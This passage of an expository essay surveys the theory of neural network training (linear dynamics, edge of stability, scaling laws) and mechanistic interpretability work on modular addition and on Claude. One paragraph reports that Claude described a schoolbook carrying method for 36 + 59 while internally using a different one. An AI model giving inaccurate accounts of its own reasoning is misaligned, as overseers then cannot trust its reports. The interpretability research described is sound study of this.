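These data contain a shared pattern, in which both customers buy the same amount of both fruits, and a contrasting pattern, in which Ann buys more apples and Ben buys more pears. A standard method, singular value decomposition, separates the patterns and gives each a strength s, which is 4 for the shared pattern and 1 for the contrasting pattern. Ann buys (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 kg of apples and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 kg of pears.

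Let a be the strength that a pattern has reached in the network so far. It is the product of two weights, v from the inputs to the hidden units and w from the hidden units to the outputs. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

τ dv/dt = w(s − a) and τ dw/dt = v(s − a)

Here τ sets the time scale, and a higher learning rate makes it shorter. If v and w start out equal, they stay equal, and the rate of change of their product is

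τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is feedback of the kind Stein and Raidl describe, since each weight grows at a rate that depends on the other. While a is small, it grows slowly. Its growth then speeds up, and slows down again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. A pattern reaches half its full strength at t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1). If a₀ is 0.01, that takes about 0.75τ for the shared pattern and 2.30τ for the contrast. The network's predictions for Ann develop like this:

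| Time | Shared pattern (s = 4) | Contrast (s = 1) | Ann's apples | Ann's pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 kg | 0.00 kg |
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.25 kg | 0.23 kg |
| τ | 3.53 | 0.07 | 1.80 kg | 1.73 kg |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.36 | 2.18 kg | 1.82 kg |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.97 | 2.48 kg | 1.52 kg |

At time τ the network predicts nearly the right total for each customer but hardly distinguishes between them. It learns the difference between Ann and Ben later.

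This order results from the architecture. A linear network with a single layer of weights can compute the same predictions, but its patterns follow τ da/dt = s − a, so starting from zero they all reach half their final strength at about 0.69τ, however strong they are. The theory also predicts that if the two-layer network has only one hidden unit, and so can learn only one pattern, gradient descent will settle on the stronger one. The network will then predict 2 kg of each fruit for both customers, however long training lasts.

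The formula also gives the effect of the starting weights. Raising a₀ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the time the contrast takes to reach half strength from 2.30τ to 1.10τ. A similar effect occurs in nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its weights had to change a great deal, and they lined up with those of the three units. When they used a factor 300 times as large, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. Theorists call these regimes "rich" and "lazy", respectively, and can often predict which settings produce each.

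### Where the solution stops working

The exact solution requires the inputs to be uncorrelated and equally strong, as they are for Ann and Ben, and the steps to be small enough to treat as continuous change. It also requires v to equal w and the starting weights to line up with the patterns, so that the patterns do not compete for the same hidden units.

Some of these assumptions matter less than one might expect. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 32 items, related like the branches of a family tree, with 1,000 features each. The network began with small random weights, and its learning curves stayed close to the formula. The learning curves of a network with tanh units also stayed close, but they warned that this probably depends on the task. A tanh unit is nearly linear only while its total input is small, so the formula should become less accurate as the weights grow.

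A more basic limit is that a linear network can only learn to produce weighted sums, however many layers it has, so it cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on. Image classifiers and language models depend on such functions, so the formula cannot describe most of what they learn. The order of learning may carry over, since Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to narrow the gap between linear and ordinary networks by analysing networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total is negative, using modules made from linear networks.

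Another approach is to prove which functions training can find, without calculating its course. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers data in which every example has many labels, some simple and some complex. A picture labelled as a car might also have labels for wheels, windows and dark areas. If each complex label is a simple function of simpler ones, a form of gradient descent that trains one layer at a time will learn them all efficiently, even if the labels are not marked as simple or complex. The same complex label might be impossible to learn without the others.

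This supports Poggio's suggestion that language models learn well because they receive feedback at many small steps. But the proof requires every example to come with all its labels, and Daniely notes that real examples usually come with only one. Engineers also normally train all the layers together.

### Learning rates and the edge of stability

In the network with one weight, training failed when η went above 0.25. The error in that network has a constant curvature of 8, and gradient descent on an error with constant curvature fails when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a network with many weights, the curvature differs between directions and changes during training. Researchers call the largest curvature across all directions at a given moment the sharpness.

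In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which measures the error on all the training examples before each step. In three architectures trained to classify small images, they found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 for 0.02. This regime is called the edge of stability. One might have expected engineers to need a learning rate low enough to keep 2/η well above the sharpness.

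Later work explained why training does not break down there. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth in the direction of greatest curvature. As the swings grow, they push the weights towards a region of lower curvature, so the sharpness falls again. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and obtained an equation for the smooth path that remains. The equation includes a penalty for high curvature, and according to Simon and colleagues, its predictions closely match the actual path of the weights in realistic networks.

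Researchers can now explain a good part of the edge of stability, even though training is as nonlinear and full of feedback as it was in 2021. At that time, it was fair to list the phenomenon, as Stein and Raidl do, among the surprising ones that show how opaque learning is. Researchers still lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises, except in simple cases such as linear networks. They also have not fully extended the equation to the methods engineers use most, which estimate the error from small random batches and adjust the step size for each weight.

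### From small networks to large ones

The best learning rate normally depends on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. If every input to a unit is 1 and a training step raises each of its weights by 0.001, the unit's total rises by 0.1 with 100 inputs but by 10 with 10,000 inputs. A learning rate that suits a narrow network may therefore be far too high for a wide one. Finding the right value by trial and error takes a lot of computation if each trial means training a large model.

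Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. They write the learning rate as η₀ · widthᶜ, where theory supplies the exponent c for each kind of layer and engineers only need to find η₀. In tests on language models of different widths, the best η₀ fell as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the new one. Engineers can therefore find a good η₀ on a small model and use it for a large one.

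Stein and Raidl say that people have a "pragmatic understanding" of training if they can anticipate its general behaviour and design it to get the behaviour they want. By that standard, this method improves our understanding. However, the mathematics behind it describes infinitely wide networks and only partly explains why the best learning rate stabilises at the modest widths that people use.

*Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, names this as the one notable practical success of learning mechanics. The reviewer argues that people could have found even this scaling by experiment or with very simple models. The reviewer also thinks the field has mostly explained things people already knew, and reports that engineers of large language models have found little use for it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that theory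 already guides practice, but it matters less for understanding, because explaining a known fact still adds to understanding.

### What the loss predicts, and what it leaves out

The regularity with the most influence on practice is the scaling law. For a given family of architectures, the loss, which is the average error on new data, falls as a power of the amount of computation, data or weights:

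loss = k · x^(−α)

Here x is one of the three quantities, when the other two are not limiting the network's performance, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the loss by about 21 per cent, and halving the loss would take 1,024 times as much data. Developers can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

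Theorists do not know why the loss follows this law, and no theory can reliably predict α from the data and architecture in realistic cases. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* describes one possible explanation, in which the smooth line hides many small S-shaped steps, each marking the learning of one ability. The two patterns in the fruit data would be a miniature version of this. The response's author thinks that predicting α would be a good test of any theory, because this one number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together.

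A model's loss reveals little about what the model has learned, as figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the average of −log p on text that the models had not seen, where p is the probability a model assigned to the next token. This average was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If the logarithm is natural, a typical next token had a probability of about 37 per cent under GPT-3.5 and has more than 45 per cent now. As the loss fell, the models went from fluent conversation to what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody could tell in advance that these abilities would appear at those values. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027*,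 he expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be.

Conversely, models with a similar loss can have very different abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. The loss measures only the first stage of training, and he attributes almost all the progress between the two models to later stages and to the shift to models that reason before they answer.

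OpenAI's loss also began to fall much faster in 2026. The company credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent automation. Some of the change may come from how the loss is measured. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and critics worry that the figures do not correct for this. The test also uses only a small amount of text. But a real acceleration would not contradict the scaling laws, which hold for one family of architectures at a time and don't predict when researchers will find a better method.

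### Physics, biology and meaning

Simon and colleagues concede that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, the analysis of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. In the fruit example, the equation for a contains the strength of a pattern but nothing about what the pattern represents, so the network would learn in exactly the same way if the numbers described two patients and two symptoms. To find out that one hidden unit distinguishes Ann from Ben, someone has to compare the weights with the data. This takes a minute with two customers, but it is much harder with a language model, which has learned from trillions of tokens.

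*Quick paper review* considers this a more serious limit than the comparison with physics suggests. It argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of discovering the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so even if it succeeds it will fall short of a theory of deep learning. The CoinRun agents support this view, since a researcher could know the sharpness throughout their training and predict how fast their scores would rise without learning whether they were following the coin or the wall.

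A reader who commented on the review suggested instead that, if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about language models, people may lack a theory of the data. The reviewer replied that data cannot be the whole answer, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory. The linear network illustrates why, because its learning depends on both the strengths of the patterns in the data and the number of layers. A standard method finds these patterns in fruit purchases, but nobody has an equally good way to find the ones that matter in ordinary text.

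In a footnote, Simon and colleagues compare their three sciences to Marr's levels, with learning mechanics at the hardware level. The match is loose, because learning mechanics describes how training produces a system and so belongs in the learning column of Nishihara's table. Their comparison with evolution works better. They hope learning mechanics will help explain the mechanisms inside trained networks, as evolution helps explain those inside animals. Evolution explains much about the eye, but anatomists still had to dissect eyes to learn how they are built.

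## What analysis of trained networks has recovered

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activity to work out which algorithm it follows. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording pointed to a record of failed attempts, even with networks that only read handwritten digits. The first clear successes came from small arithmetic tasks, where a network has to learn a rule rather than thousands of unrelated facts.

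### Late success at modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because clock time repeats every 12 hours. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 would be 37, since 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign, and turns each number into an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. An attention layer brings information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 ReLU units transforms this information, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

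The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and works much like the penalty on squared weights in regularisation.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

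### The algorithm in the weights

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of its embeddings. Out of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any real strength, and the later layers used five of those. This revealed the representation. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, and does so five times, at a different frequency each time. The algorithm has four steps:

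1. For each frequency k, encode a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, and encode b in the same way. The five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
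4. Add up the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

Take 100 + 50 at the frequency k = 14. The number 100 lies 14 × 100/113 = 12.39 turns around the circle. Whole turns make no difference, so its angle is 0.39 of a turn, or 140.2°, with a cosine of −0.768 and a sine of 0.640. The number 50 lies at 70.1°, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940. The second step gives

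cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The number 37 lies at exactly this angle, so its score is cos(0) = 1. The network never has to subtract 113, because going around the circle does this automatically.

One frequency is not enough, however. At k = 14 the number 45 lies only 3.2° away from 37 and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate the two:

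| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five frequencies count equally, 53 and 21 tie for the highest total among the wrong answers. The network has more than 200,000 weights, and a few lines of trigonometry describe what they do.

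Nanda and colleagues checked this description against the network. They found combinations of ReLU units whose activity closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Of the 512 units, 433 followed mainly a single frequency. Replacing the activity of those 433 units with formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the components the description left out did not improve the network's performance.

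These are better tests than the ones Jonas and Kording ran on a microprocessor, because the researchers had a specific algorithm in mind and could replace the network's parts with the algorithm's formulas. The result also comes close to passing Marr's test for physiologists, since anyone who has read the four steps can write the program.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers explain the sudden improvement. Once they knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well earlier versions of the network did with only those frequencies, or without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually switched to the trigonometric algorithm on the training sums, although its test scores hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the test scores jumped. The researchers had to understand the network before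 they could explain its training, whereas Lillicrap and Kording had recommended studying training in order to understand networks.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seemed to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers equal weight. Both kinds placed numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention added the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying cosines and sines together.

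The networks with constant attention appeared to use an easier method, which Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. If the numbers lie at angles A and B, the line from the centre through this midpoint has the angle (A + B)/2, so every pair with the same sum falls on the same line. The network only has to find which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in, and for this it needs absolute values but no multiplication. The two algorithms score a candidate c as follows:

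clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so the pizza algorithm cannot tell these sums apart. A network can make up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when restricted to one circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

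The extra factor also made it possible to test which algorithm a network used. The score of the correct answer depended heavily on the difference between the two inputs in a typical pizza network, and much less in a typical clock network. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once.

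Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this division. They grouped the ReLU units by frequency and examined the total input to each group. In nearly all the networks with either kind of attention, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, these inputs formed a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They concluded that a network could in theory contain a clock, but that training does not produce one. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate.

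The comparison covered hundreds of networks, so it is strong evidence about the first layer. It does not overturn the trigonometric account of the output, which is based on the ReLU units' outputs rather than their inputs. But the idea that attention did the multiplying now looks wrong, even though it had passed several careful tests.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed one description that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is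 in both lists. The method works because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor other than 1.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but a frequency can still sort numbers into loose groups. At k = 14, each step of 8 moves a number only 3.2° around the circle, so 29, 37, 45 and 53 are close together. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A unit with this frequency is active for a whole group, and units with another frequency are active for different groups. The right answer is the number that the groups have in common. In the table above, 45 scores well at k = 14 but badly at k = 35, so it is not the answer.

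They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm. Here n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus a thousand times as large, 11 are enough. When the researchers trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. For the modulus 66, which has factors, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact groups.

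The one exception is networks with a single layer of hidden units and no trainable embedding, which learn nearly every available frequency, about n/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change by altering the architecture but do not know why it happens.

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their shared description at Marr's computational level. This is partly justified, because the description explains why the networks' answers are right and does not depend on the details of the units. But the computational theory of modular addition is about remainders and why someone would want them, as with hours on a clock. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when the total is 113 or more fits that theory equally well, and it has no frequencies or groups. The approximate remainder theorem describes how a network finds the answer, so it is better seen as an algorithm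 stated in general terms. McCracken and colleagues themselves call their discovery a "universal abstract algorithm". Similarly, "divide and conquer" describes how quicksort and merge sort both work, not what sorting is.

The shared description makes it more plausible that studying one network can reveal something about others. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features and trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images.

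Networks that had learned modular multiplication at first looked much less tidy, because they seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the method of analysis. The ordinary Fourier transform suits addition, but multiplication has its own, under which the network uses only a few frequencies. A network can therefore look incomprehensible merely because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. This one multiplies by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponents serve as logarithms. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7.

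### Deriving the algorithm from the training

None of this explains why gradient descent finds circles and frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this question in a network with one layer of 512 hidden units that adds modulo 23. After training, each unit's input and output weights follow cosine waves with the same frequency, w. The weight from input number j is proportional to cos(wj + φ), and the weight to output j to cos(wj + ψ), where φ and ψ are the waves' phases, or starting points. The output phase ψ is always twice the input phase φ.

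The doubling is easiest to understand if the unit squares its total input, as in the version He and colleagues analysed mathematically. Squaring cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) produces, among other terms, cos(w(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this term by an output weight whose phase is 2φ cancels the phases and leaves cos(w(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the right answer.

Before training, the random weights of each unit contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that, if the starting weights are small, each frequency in each unit develops almost independently of the others. The strength of a frequency grows at a rate that depends on cos D, where D is the mismatch 2φ − ψ, while D moves towards zero at a rate that depends on sin D. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, much as it did for the patterns in the fruit purchases. So a frequency that starts slightly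 stronger and better matched than the rest soon dominates its unit. The researchers compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

A single unit gives a poor answer because squaring also produces unwanted terms. These depend on φ, and they mostly cancel when many units with evenly spread phases contribute to the total. He and colleagues calculated what remains. Up to a constant factor, the score of answer j is

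−1 + (p/2)·[j = x + y] + (p/4)·([j = 2x] + [j = 2y])

where p is the modulus and each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it holds modulo p and 0 if not. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 4.75, and all the others score −1. The theory therefore predicts which wrong answers come closest.

The researchers also tested the theory's prediction that only the even part of the ReLU function, which has the same value for an input and its negative, should matter. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square after training, the network still got every sum right. When they used the input itself or its cube, which have no even part, accuracy dropped to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing.

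According to McCracken and colleagues, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proved that a one-layer network that uses every frequency has the largest possible gap between right and wrong answers. This shows why the solution is good, but not that training must reach it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that starting an analysis by splitting the weights into frequencies presupposes that frequencies matter, and tries instead to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

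This work connects the two columns of Nishihara's table, because it starts from a learning rule and ends with the learned algorithm. It is also the best evidence that people can sometimes understand a trained network from how it was constructed. But gradient descent and modular arithmetic were both familiar long before anyone expected the circles, and researchers derived the circles only after Nanda and colleagues, among others, had found them in the weights.

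### Tracing a language model's steps

Language models are much harder to analyse. They perform many tasks, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. *Circuit Tracing*, published by researchers at Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for dealing with this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to the public.

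Researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the layers of units inside Claude. The replacement model has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Since the graph describes the replacement model, they test it on Claude itself by suppressing or exchanging features.

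Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Claude first inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, while also using a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained network used two sets of features in parallel to add 36 and 59. One set estimated the sum. The other worked out its last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorised table, so that a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

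When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing them. So asking a model how it works cannot replace examining it, just as introspection does not reveal how people see depth.

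The training objective would not have been a reliable guide either, because Claude sometimes plans its rhymes, whereas a model that learns to predict one token at a time might be expected to improvise them. When Claude had to follow a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the next line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

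Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Even in these, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement does not match Claude exactly, and the method takes Claude's attention patterns as given. Anthropic added that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt.

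The explanation of 36 + 59 is therefore much less complete than the one for modular addition. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside their description, the network improved, but Claude could not be expected to keep working after the same treatment. Still, replacing Texas with California gave good evidence that one step in a particular answer is real, and it let the researchers predict what the model would say when they changed that step.

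In July 2026 Anthropic published a broader result, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of human thought in which most mental processing is automatic and a person can report and reason with only a small part of it. The researchers found a similar division in Claude, which has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and use in reasoning. This might help to explain why Claude misdescribed its own arithmetic, if the steps took place outside that set. Although the finding is ambitious, it does not bring a full description of Claude much closer, because even a complete account of those representations would leave out the much larger amount of automatic processing.

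Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reviewed the field in *Understanding Large Language Models* in the same month and reached a similar judgement. They describe successes in finding features and circuits, but consider the methods far from explaining everything language models do.

### When several explanations fit

In this field, a circuit is a part of a network that performs a recognisable job. Researchers usually accept an account of a circuit if it reproduces the network's behaviour and passes tests like the ones above. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one account can pass. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation.

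Many candidate explanations passed. Different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network's internal changes when the researchers intervened, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. The earlier circuit, which computes AND under one reading of its voltages and OR under another, is a simple case of the same problem.

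These networks were tiny, so the results do not establish how many explanations would fit a large model. They do show that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. One response is that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. If two accounts predict the same effects for every intervention anyone cares about, either is enough for controlling the network. But the two may differ on unfamiliar inputs, so this response is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network will do with them.

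Another response is to demand more kinds of evidence, and Marr's levels may help in practice. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2024 framework by Martina Vilas and colleagues, under which an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria. As McCracken and colleagues summarise it, researchers should look for what stays the same across levels and use findings at one level to limit the explanations they accept at another. Someone who finds a circuit for addition would also have to state which function it computes, show that the proposed algorithm computes that function, including its errors, and check that the units can carry it out. Also in 2024, Zhonghao He and colleagues suggested matching methods to levels, with behavioural tests for the computation, studies of representations for the algorithm and interventions on units for the implementation.

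In the work on modular addition, correct answers alone could not show whether a network used the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm. Researchers made progress by comparing the pattern of scores, the inputs to the ReLU units and the behaviour of many separately trained networks. The derivation from gradient descent added another kind of evidence, since an explanation is more believable if researchers can show that training produces the algorithm it describes.

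### How hard it is to find a circuit

Finding circuits may also take too much computation. The 512 ReLU units in Nanda and colleagues' network have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, far too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer. Several remain intractable even when features such as circuit size are kept small.

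Results like these always rest on an assumption, and one popular assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was recently refuted. It said that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires an exponential number of steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the same month. Any claim that finding a circuit must take exponential time because of this hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. Proofs that a search is NP-hard are unaffected, because they show that it is intractable as long as P and NP differ.

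The results about small circuits are in between. They come from a theory of when a problem becomes manageable because some quantity, such as circuit size, is small, and they usually assume that certain classes of problem in that theory, known as the W-hierarchy, are distinct. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), an earlier comparison of how hard different classifiers are to explain, relies on an assumption of this type. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that at least the lowest of these classes is distinct from the manageable problems. The failure of that hypothesis removes one reason to believe this but does not prove it false.

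The hardness proofs concern the worst possible networks, and training may produce much more orderly ones. In the networks for modular addition, most units followed a single frequency, and a Fourier transform revealed this without any search through subsets. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that is not the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers automated methods that come with proofs about the circuits they find. Such methods would not contradict the hardness results, because they may be slow on some networks or work only on small ones. Nobody knows how orderly the relevant parts of large language models are, so the hardness proofs are a good reason to distrust any method that is claimed to find the best circuit every time.

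### Doubts about the aim

Some researchers think that a full description of a large model is the wrong goal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for anyone to grasp. Their argument is close to Lillicrap and Kording's worry about compression. They prefer to start from large-scale patterns in a model's activity, as people do with other complex systems.

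Nanda has also moved in this direction. In December 2025 the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that help with particular practical problems. Others remain committed to ambitious reverse-engineering but accept how much is missing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 29 researchers including Nanda and Lindsey, describes the field's unsolved problems.

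The doubts are persuasive about complete descriptions, which would have to include every fact a model has learned, but less persuasive about particular procedures. A person can understand Claude's table of last digits in a minute, even though nobody understands the whole model.
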